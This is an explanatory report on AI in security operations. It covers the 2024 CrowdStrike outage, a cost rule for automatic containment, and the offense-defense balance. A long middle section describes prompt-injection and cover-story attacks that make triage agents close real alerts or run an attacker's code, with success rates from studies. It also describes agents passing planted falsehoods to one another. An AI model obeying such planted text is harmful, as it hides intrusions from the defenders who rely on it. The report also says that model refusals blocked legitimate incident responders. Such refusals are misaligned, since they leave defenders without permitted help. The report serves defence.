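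CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. It involved neither an AI agent nor a containment action, but it shows what can happen when a company makes a privileged change on millions of machines at once:

1. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a small file with new instructions for recognizing suspicious behavior.
2. The instructions referred to 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have touched.
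3. The sensor runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, so its error crashed the whole computer.
4. The sensor also loads when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Many computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to go to each one, start it in recovery mode and delete the file. About ten days after the crashes, CrowdStrike reported that roughly 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

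The change failed Ferguson's test that people should be able to undo an action as quickly as the system took it, even though reversing it only meant deleting one file. A containment system can fail the same test if it isolates the machines that administrators need to lift the isolation.

CrowdStrike had tested the file, but the checking program had its own flaw and let it through. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never had to look for it. CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, but it sent these instruction files to all customers at once so they would get protection quickly.

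Afterward, the company made the sensor check how many items it has before reading them and added tests for this kind of mismatch. It began releasing the files in stages, first to its own machines and then to growing groups of customers. It also gave customers more control over when their machines receive the files. Two outside firms reviewed the sensor's code and the company's quality checks.

Releasing updates in stages is the most relevant change for automatic defense. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would go without a new protection for an hour or so, which could hurt during a fast attack, but the delay is usually worth it. Staged release should also apply to the detection rules that SafeMind drafts and to updates of the model behind Charlotte AI's verdicts, since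 an error in either could reach many customers at once.

### A rule for acting without approval

A company can decide which actions to automate by comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real attack, *D* the damage that immediate containment avoids, and *C* the cost of the disruption if the alert is false. The company should contain automatically when:

**p × D > (1 − p) × C**

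Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which automatic action is worthwhile:

**p > C / (C + D)**

*D*, the damage that automatic containment prevents, is easy to overestimate. If an analyst would look at the alert in ten minutes anyway, automation prevents only the damage the intruder would do in those ten minutes, not the damage from the whole attack.

In the first example, which uses invented figures, isolating a laptop by mistake costs $400 in lost work and help-desk time. If the alert is real, there is a 2% chance that the intruder uses the wait to begin an attack that costs $1 million, so *D* is $20,000. The company should isolate the laptop whenever the probability that the alert is real is above 2%.

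If a successful attack on a hospital server that holds medication records would cost $5 million, and the intruder has a 10% chance of completing one while a manager decides, *D* is $500,000. If isolating the server by mistake forces the wards onto paper and costs $1 million, the threshold is 67%.

| Case | Damage avoided (*D*) | Disruption (*C*) | Act automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $20,000 | $400 | 2% |
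| Isolate the hospital server | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 67% |
| Isolate the server after encryption seems to have begun | $4,500,000 | $1,000,000 | 18% |
| Block only the server's internet traffic and lock one suspicious account | $300,000 | $50,000 | 14% |

In the earlier example of a triage system that is right 98% of the time, about a third of the escalated alerts were real. That share is easily high enough to justify isolating the laptop automatically. Isolating a laptop for each of the 296 escalated alerts would waste about $79,000 on the 198 false ones and avoid nearly $2 million in damage from the 98 real ones. A person should decide whether to isolate the hospital server, because a one-in-three chance that the alert is real isn't high enough to do it automatically.

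The last two rows matter more than the exact figures. Once files on the server start changing the way ransomware changes them, the intruder will probably finish within the ten minutes, and waiting for a manager becomes the riskier choice. Before then, the hospital can take a smaller step that leaves the wards with their records but makes it harder for an intruder to send data out. A SOC that can only isolate a server completely or leave it alone will often have to wait when a smaller step would have helped.

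The hospital's dollar figures also leave out harm to patients, which either a mistaken isolation or the ransomware itself can cause. Some hospitals may reasonably exclude certain machines from automatic isolation, whatever the score. They then need someone on call who can decide within minutes whether to isolate those machines, because otherwise the machines are undefended at night.

The rule has a more serious weakness, which the 2024 outage illustrates. It treats each alert separately, but one bad detection rule can produce thousands of false alerts at once. Isolating 5,000 laptops by mistake costs $2 million at $400 each, and probably far more, because nobody is left to take over anyone else's work. A company should therefore cap the number of machines that its software may isolate in an hour, perhaps at 20, and page a person when the software reaches the cap. A real worm would also trigger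 that page, so the person on call would have to work out quickly whether the cause was an attack or a software mistake.

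## Whether attackers can turn defensive AI against its owner

An attacker who can influence a security agent's verdicts gains some control over whatever the agent is allowed to do. If the agent is allowed to close alerts, the attacker can try to get it to close alerts about their own activity. If it is allowed to isolate machines without approval, the attacker can try to make it isolate the ones the company needs most.

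### Why a defensive agent is exposed

A SOC can't keep text written by attackers away from its agents, because that text is part of the evidence. Intruders choose the names of their files, the wording of their phishing emails and the commands they run. Even someone with no access can put text into a company's logs. A web server usually records the address each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can write anything in either. In the invented case of Maria's stolen session token, the thief could change the browser name to that of the company's backup program, and an agent might then mistake the 4,000 downloads for routine work.

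Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the evidence together as text and can't reliably separate the two. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker needs no separate step to deliver an injection to a security operations center, because the request that carries the attack can also carry the text meant to excuse it.

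Attackers can also deliberately trigger false alarms. Someone who repeatedly tries to log in as the finance director may get the director's account locked, a trick that worked on simple lockout rules long before AI. An hourly cap on automatic actions, like the one suggested earlier for isolating laptops, limits the harm.

### The attacks CrowdStrike documented in 2025

In its February report, CrowdStrike describes one attempt to mislead a defender's AI, in which attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI that sorts incoming mail. The company doesn't say whether the email got through, and it wrote that such techniques had not yet worked consistently at scale. That may change, since by August criminals were developing tools to plant text for AI agents to read, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

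The report's better-known figure, that attackers exploited AI tools at more than 90 organizations, comes from the malicious Nx packages. It provides little evidence about whether attackers can deceive a defensive agent, because the code was already running on the victims' computers and could instruct their AI tools directly. The figure counts customers whose systems ran the code, and CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of them lost credentials.

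Two other cases involved the software around AI models. Since April 2025, attackers have exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install malware, including ransomware. A SOC that builds its own agents on such a platform has to patch it as urgently as it would a firewall, since an intruder who controls the platform could probably change the agents' instructions. Attackers also published a counterfeit of the connector that lets AI agents use Postmark, an email service. The counterfeit forwarded users' emails to the attackers while the agents did their normal work, so the attackers didn't need to mislead a model.

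### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to label log entries, summarize them or recommend a response, and each test included 120 malicious entries. Blunt orders to ignore its instructions never changed a label and rarely affected the other tasks. Orders disguised as encoded data never worked. The other two kinds were much more successful:

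| Task | False claim of authority | Imitation of trusted output |
|---|---|---|
| Label an entry | 68% without defenses, 33% with | 17% without, 16% with |
| Summarize it | 49% without, 24% with | 96% without, 38% with |
| Recommend a response | 34% without, 20% with | 39% without, 10% with |

The defended model received a warning that log fields were untrusted data, and it had to choose from a fixed set of answers. This defense cut the average success rate across all four kinds of text from 26.6% to 11.8%. But an attacker would choose a kind that works, such as the two in the table. For those, the average fell from about 50% to 24%, and a filter that removed suspicious phrases did about as well.

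Summarizing was the easiest task to corrupt, although it seems safe for AI because a summary doesn't disable anything. The misleading summaries usually left out the attack or played it down and seldom called it benign outright, so a check for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them.

Newer models resist planted orders better, but plausible cover stories can still mislead them. In Canale's simulation, planted orders made a smaller Gemini model close one attack and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another AI model write cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had approved the activity, and put them in fields that an intruder controls. That model saw each verdict before trying again. The smaller Gemini model closed 22% of the attacks after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. These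 figures exclude attacks that the models had closed without any planted text.

Canale's fixed limits on which alerts the model could close helped again, reducing the shares to 30% for the smaller model and 8% for Gemini 4. In Canale's complete system, the cover stories hid none of the seven attacks they targeted, but seven is a small sample. If a third of such attempts succeeded in general, all seven would still fail about 6% of the time.

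The attacker in these tests saw every verdict, which a real intruder usually wouldn't. A well-funded group could get around this by practicing on its own copy of the product or on the same underlying model.

Cover stories can also work inside program files. *ALIBI* (2026) describes a way to add them to finished malware without changing how the malware behaves. A model can reject instructions to call a file harmless, but a cover story contains none. The same added text got 10 of 39 malicious programs past Windows Defender, which had detected all 39 before, so the weakness isn't limited to language models.

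Filtering therefore works poorly against cover stories. A filter can search for instructions, but a false explanation may look just like a true one, so the defender has to check it against a source the attacker can't write to. If a command is described as part of an approved repair, the agent should look for that repair in the company's ticket system and confirm that it covers that machine at that time. This check can still fail against intruders who read internal documents first, as SCATTERED SPIDER did, because they may find a real repair to cite.

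Training on known attacks isn't a reliable fix either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### When the agent can run commands

A misled triage agent gives a wrong verdict, but a misled agent that can run commands may do much more harm. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, showed this with an attack on AI code reviewers. Its researchers planted text across the source code of a software library, then asked an agent to check the library for security problems. The agent ran the attacker's code on the reviewer's machine.

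The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes where the agent approves its own commands, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. The researchers tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

AI Now concludes that nobody can fix this within current models and advises against using AI agents for cyber defense at all. It doesn't think human approval solves the problem, since people under time pressure approve requests out of habit. The claim that current models can't be fixed fits the other evidence, since some attacks still worked against every defense. But advising against all use goes too far for a SOC that would otherwise leave most of its alerts unread. A company can have an agent review strangers' code on an isolated machine with no passwords, where a hijacked agent has little to steal. It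 can also let a triage agent return verdicts without being able to run commands.

AI Now's warning also covers agents whose output feeds an automated process or informs security decisions, a category that includes almost any triage agent. For triage agents, Canale's results are more useful than a general ban because they show how much a SOC can reduce the risk by limiting which alerts the agent may close.

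### Whether a falsehood spreads between agents

CrowdStrike's agents share a memory, so false information that misleads one of them could reach the rest. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) demonstrates a similar problem. One agent reads the attacker's material and repeats the attacker's request in its own report. The other agents treat the report as reliable because it comes from within the system, and they run the attacker's code on the user's device.

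Suppose a cover story misleads any one agent 20% of the time. If five agents investigate independently, the chance that it misleads all five is:

**0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%**

If all five rely on the first agent's note in the shared memory, the chance could be as high as 20%. The three-role system that Tsegai and colleagues built should do better because one role challenges another's verdict. But they designed it to correct failed investigations, and a good cover story might mislead all three roles if they read the same planted text.

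An agent with memory can also keep relying on a false explanation after the attack that introduced it. Maria's thief could start by taking 50 files with a browser disguised as the backup program. If an agent closes that alert and stores the explanation, the theft of 4,000 files the next week will match activity it has already approved. A sensible rule would be to record who wrote each note and on what evidence, and never to let an agent close an alert only because an AI closed a similar one before.

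Planted text could even spread false information from one organization to another if the model's instructions are the only thing separating clients' data, as they were in the custom agent that Yovanovich tested.

### CrowdStrike's advice

CrowdStrike's recommendation to "secure AI" asks for six main measures. The February report doesn't match them to its own cases, but most of them fit one:

| Measure | In practice | Where it would help |
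|---|---|---|
| Monitor employees' AI use | List the AI tools on each computer and inspect what goes into them | Nx packages, if a coding tool suddenly searches for passwords |
| Control access | Give each tool only the files and accounts its task needs | Limits what any hijacked tool can steal |
| Classify data | Label confidential files so that software can keep them out of prompts | Mostly accidental leaks |
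| Protect in-house AI while it runs | Check its inputs for prompt injection | The phishing email, if the company built its own mail triage |
| Vet suppliers | Confirm who publishes a connector before installing it | The counterfeit Postmark connector |
| Check configurations and vulnerabilities | Patch AI software and the code it depends on | Langflow |

Monitoring can be intrusive. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* describes a March 2026 update that inspects what employees type into desktop programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. The update looks for injection attacks, leaked data and breaches of company policy.

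CrowdStrike also tells organizations to decide in advance who responds to an incident and how the business will keep running. For a SOC, that should include a plan for triaging alerts if it has to switch off its own AI agents.

### Falcon Guardian

On 1 September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) launched Falcon Guardian, which watches and restricts AI agents on employees' computers. It succeeds an earlier product that could already find unapproved AI, and SiliconANGLE identifies enforcement as the main addition. Guardian works roughly as follows:

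1. The Falcon sensor lists the AI agents on each computer, including dormant ones, and records who installed them.
2. Guardian links each prompt to the tools the agent used and to the files, programs and network connections that followed.
3. The customer decides which types of agent may run, and Guardian blocks the others.
4. If an agent behaves maliciously, analysts can trace which systems it affected, and Guardian can block the behavior.

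The first step is to find the agents, because a company can't restrict those it doesn't know about. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that one large customer had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 active. The 18,000 figure comes from a CrowdStrike keynote and may include many copies of the same few coding tools.

The second step should help most against hijacking. If an employee asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts reading saved passwords, the mismatch is suspicious even if the planted text looked innocent. An ordinary EDR sensor could record that the agent read the passwords, but not what the employee had asked it to do.

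Parts of Guardian weren't ready at launch. In a longer announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) said the gateway, a central checkpoint for traffic to AI models, was not yet in beta. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) added a "kill switch" that cuts off access to chosen models. The product page now lists direct controls inside five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. It still marks the behavioral baselines meant to reveal a compromised agent as "coming soon", along with coverage of Linux and cloud systems, although the September announcement had included Linux computers.

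According to NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, specialist products are often more mature than Guardian at detecting planted text, but they lack CrowdStrike's records of what happens on the computer afterward.

### Protecting the SOC's own agents

Guardian suits business AI and coding assistants better than triage agents. It could help in a case like AI Now's, where a security engineer's coding agent runs an unexpected command on a laptop. But a triage agent misled by a cover story closes an alert, which is its normal job, so there is no unusual command for Guardian to block.

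CrowdStrike's launch material and product page don't name Charlotte AI among the agents that Guardian protects, so customers depend largely on Charlotte AI's built-in safeguards. CrowdStrike's *Five Questions Security Teams Need to Ask to Use Generative AI Responsibly* tells buyers to ask how a tool resists prompt injection and poisoned data, and they should ask CrowdStrike the same question. A good answer would include the share of attacks that Charlotte AI closes when an attacker can retry cover stories, as in Canale's test.

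CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids*, from 2024, explains that separate agents assemble and validate Charlotte AI's answers to guard against statements that the source data doesn't support. This safeguard doesn't address an attacker's cover story, because the story is in the source data. In Canale's triage tests, the models closed real attacks even though no answer cited an event missing from the evidence, so a check for invented events would have caught none of those mistakes.

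CrowdStrike lets customers set the rules for closing alerts, so those rules may matter more than Guardian. A team can prohibit closing alerts based on text an outsider could have written. It can also add cover stories to the known attacks it plants during exercises and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

The kill switch needs similar planning. If a SOC's custom agents reach the same model through the same gateway as the company's other AI, shutting off a hijacked business agent could also shut off the SOC's agents. An attacker might provoke the shutdown to break in while alerts pile up.

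## Whether AI favors defenders or attackers

Adam Meyers told IT Brew that AI lets defenders start to "invert" their old dilemma. The claim holds only if somebody or something acts on an alert before the intruder finishes. Organizations that can respond that fast, and can fix the flaws AI finds, will probably gain more from AI than their attackers do. The rest will probably lose ground, and they likely include many of the hospitals and local governments that ransomware groups already target.

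### The dilemma and its inversion

Suppose a defender stops each attempted break-in with probability 0.99. The chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts is:

**0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%**

If a defender stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is only 37%. AI makes this worse if it lets attackers try more often. With 200 attempts, the chance of stopping them all falls to 13%, and the defender has to halve the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%, to get back to 37%.

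The inversion begins once the intruder is inside, where every further step risks an alert. In CrowdStrike's *Tune In*, Meyers applies this even to someone who enters through a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. If the intruder needs eight steps and each has a 30% chance of detection, the chance of escaping notice is:

**(1 − 0.30)⁸ ≈ 6%**

If an intrusion takes eight steps and a detection system has an independent 70% chance of missing each one, the system will still notice about 94% of intruders. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) presents the cases for both attackers and defenders and calls it unclear which side AI will favor.

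The 6% figure is too low, partly because the steps aren't independent. An intruder with a real administrator's password looks normal at every step. If half of intruders have a 50% chance of detection per step and the other half only 10%, the average is still 30%, but 22% of all intruders escape notice.

Time matters more. An alert at the seventh step is worthless if the response takes longer than the eighth. Suppose the steps come at regular intervals and each again has a 30% chance of raising an alert. The earlier timing examples had a team that needs 25 minutes and AI agents that need 10.5. Counting only the alerts that leave enough time to respond, the chance that the intruder finishes is:

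| Time from alert to containment | A step every 10 minutes | A step every 4 minutes | A step every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 17% | 70% | 100% |
| 10.5 minutes | 12% | 17% | 100% |
| 30 seconds (automatic) | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If AI speeds the intruder up from a step every ten minutes to one every four, the unaided team's losses rise from 17% of the time to 70%. If the team also adopts AI agents, the figure returns to 17%. In this model, AI shifts the odds toward the defender only if it speeds up the defender's response more than it speeds up the intruder. Against an intruder who takes a step every minute, only automatic containment works.

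AI lets attackers make more attempts and complete each step faster, but it also lets defenders respond faster and perhaps makes them more likely to detect each step. The number of steps in an attack could rise or fall, and AI agents may take far more steps than people do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events, which gave defenders many chances to notice them. Published tests of AI attackers provide little evidence about how often they would be detected. The simulated networks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so they measure whether a model can finish an attack, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

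### Who has the better models

Kurtz told CrowdStrike's September conference that there are "no tiers at all" among attackers once the best capabilities are available through a prompt, Alspach reports. In its February report, CrowdStrike still distinguished attackers by skill and resources. It judged that moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER gain the most from AI. Less skilled groups attempt more complex attacks but can't recognize errors in the model's output, while the most sophisticated have the resources to run agents with little supervision. CrowdStrike expected less human checking to be needed as models improve.

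Attackers' abilities depend partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In a simulated 32-step attack on an undefended company network, GLM-5.2 matched an earlier Claude model up to step 11 and then stalled. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An attacker relying on a model with these limits doesn't have a state's abilities.

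That was GLM-5.2, though, and its successor, GLM-5.3, is better. Z.ai held back the new model's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners tried it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models on a wider index of cybersecurity tests.

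Defenders can use some closed models before attackers can. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. CrowdStrike has a similar arrangement with OpenAI and uses GPT-5.6 Cyber, for approved defensive purposes only, in a consulting service that assesses customers' weaknesses (CrowdStrike, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company also offers a scanner that searches a customer's own code with Mythos 5 and returns the findings without giving the customer the model.

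Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting access has lost its point because free models have caught up so far. That goes a little too far. A lead of six months is valuable if defenders use it, which means that for each flaw:

**finding + fixing + installing < time until attackers have an equal model**

Defenders' lead is also less clear-cut than it seems, because some attackers misuse publicly available closed models, as the owners of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned did.

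### When the defender's model refuses

Safeguards can prevent defenders from using the best AI models even when they have access to them. When Hugging Face began investigating its July intrusion, it sent the attackers' commands and exploit code to leading commercial models. The requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, a task that would normally have taken days.

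The attacking models did not have this problem because OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards for a test, which makes the case unusual. But a criminal using an open-weight model has much the same freedom. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

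Because of the refusals, Hugging Face in effect lost the defenders' whole lead of several months when it was most useful. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program only after the investigation had needed it. Hugging Face doesn't blame the safeguards as such, but it advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen passwords in the evidence from leaving the company. Companies should check before an incident whether their usual model will read a real attack log, which they can do in an afternoon.

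### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the public catalog of known vulnerabilities had more than 100,000 entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck, the security data company that made the 2026 count, credits AI with most of the surge and says attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

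Even with a steady share, the number of flaws that attackers use would have doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports a similar rise in Google's figures, with exploitations up almost 100%. Cisco Talos found a smaller increase in exploited flaws, with additions to the US government's list of them up 37% while published flaws rose 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The lists differ, but all three counts point to more exploited flaws than a year before.

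Finding flaws helps defenders only when somebody fixes them. By 2 November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic's own dashboard shows more fixes, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard's count is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report.

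The low rate is partly due to timing. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November, so most of the reports are recent. VulnCheck emphasizes that only 15 more were marked fixed in that time. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so it rose by 208. That is progress, though Claude found nearly 12,000 new candidates in the same two months.

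The bottleneck is the people who have to check and fix the flaws. Outside security firms have checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% as real, but maintainers seem harder to convince. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data, but maintainers who spend time disproving reports do have less time to fix flaws.

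Organizations that own their code and filter the findings first do much better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credit both a better model and better techniques for separating real bugs from noise. GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Mozilla concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

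Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, who can use AI to work backward from the patch to the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, do the same with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It produced one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

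A flaw is therefore most dangerous between the release of its fix and the fix's installation. Poireault's article links to a Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. That delay alone uses up nearly half of defenders' six-to-seven-month lead.

### When both sides get better

Scholars of war use the term "offense-defense balance" for how much each side must invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces its use in cybersecurity to Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who asked in 2019 what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They argued that attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later.

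A simple model of the search for flaws shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them independently. If defenders fix everything they find in time, the number left for attackers to use is:

**100 × x × (1 − x)**

This rises until both sides find half the flaws and then falls toward zero. But suppose defenders fix only a share *f* of what they find:

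**100 × x × (1 − f × x)**

| Share that each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

As the AI that both sides share improves, the number of flaws attackers can use starts to fall only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. Below that rate, each improvement leaves attackers with more flaws to use. At Anthropic's current rate of 12% for open-source software, the number never starts to fall, while for a company like Mozilla it may already be falling.

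The model's outlook for defenders is too pessimistic in one respect. If both sides use similar AI, they will often find the same flaws, so many of the defenders' fixes will remove flaws that attackers would have found. Some of the 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which VulnCheck treats as a sign of failure, may instead be an encouraging sign that different searchers are finding the same flaws. Talos also expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can add new flaws.

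AI may also raise the share of flaws that defenders fix. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, about four in five of those it found. Maintainers of real software have to be more careful, because a patch can break it.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack one another's systems while defending identical ones. It found no significant advantage for either side once defenders had to patch without interrupting the service. The experiment challenges the common view that AI naturally favors offense, though it leaves out factors such as help desks, passwords and weekend staffing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to a similar handicap for defenders outside the laboratory. Hospitals and other critical services, unlike attackers, need proof that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and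 there is no standard way to prove it.

### Who can afford the defense

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which concerns organizations that lag behind in security, points out that any theory in which defenders eventually win depends on them investing. A defender who invests nothing loses even to an attacker who invests a little.

These organizations don't face the most advanced attackers. CrowdStrike reports that VICE SPIDER, a moderately skilled ransomware group, attacks universities, healthcare providers and local governments with well-established techniques. But CrowdStrike thinks moderately resourced groups gain the most from AI, and AI is cheap for them. Running one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

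The models needn't be expensive for the defender either. At the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues measured, a small hospital with 200 alerts a day would pay about $8,000 a year. It could pay less by using ordinary software for easy alerts and a language model only for ambiguous ones. A guest on a program described by LimaCharlie, a security vendor, recommends this approach.

Staff cost much more, because a week has 168 hours and keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, before holidays and sick leave. This is the best argument for CrowdStrike's approach, since automatic containment is most valuable to an organization with nobody on duty overnight. A small hospital could get automatic containment through a managed detection and response (MDR) provider that spreads the cost over many customers.

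Help with fixing software flaws reaches small organizations more slowly. Anthropic has put $35 million in Claude credits toward securing open-source projects, according to SecurityWeek. A town hall that runs such software benefits only after a maintainer fixes the flaw, a supplier ships the update and someone installs it. Even large firms struggle to install updates. Bill Fryberger of the consultancy EY, a CrowdStrike partner, says in CRN's *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* that the new models have so far mostly given defenders a longer list of problems, and that analysts "can't keep up with the patching."

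Direct evidence on small organizations is limited. CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers criminal intrusions of every kind, so it can't show whether a rural hospital now has less time to respond than a bank, or whether AI has helped either.

### What would show the balance shifting

A rise in recorded attacks wouldn't settle the question, because it can also come from better detection, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Four other measures would be more informative:

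| Measure | Defenders are gaining if it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws that attackers exploit | Falls while discoveries keep rising | Up between 37% and about 100% in a year |
| Zero-days exploited before disclosure | Falls | Up 42% in 2025 (CrowdStrike) |
| Share of reported flaws that maintainers patch | Passes one half | 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports |
| Gap between closed and open-weight models | Stays longer than the time needed to find, fix and install | Six to seven months |

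So far these lean toward attackers. The first could change quickly, because a large batch of fixes takes months to reach users and some of the flaws exploited this year may be the last of the old ones. If the number is still rising in late 2027, after suppliers have had a year to work through the backlog, Mozilla's optimism will look misplaced for most software.

None of the four covers intruders who log in with stolen passwords. The best measure for these intrusions would be the share that defenders contain before the intruders take any data or encrypt any files, published every year and broken down by size of organization. If that share rose at banks and fell at hospitals, AI would be helping both defenders and attackers, which an average over all customers would hide. CrowdStrike has the telemetry to calculate much of this, and cyber insurers could check the results against insurance claims.
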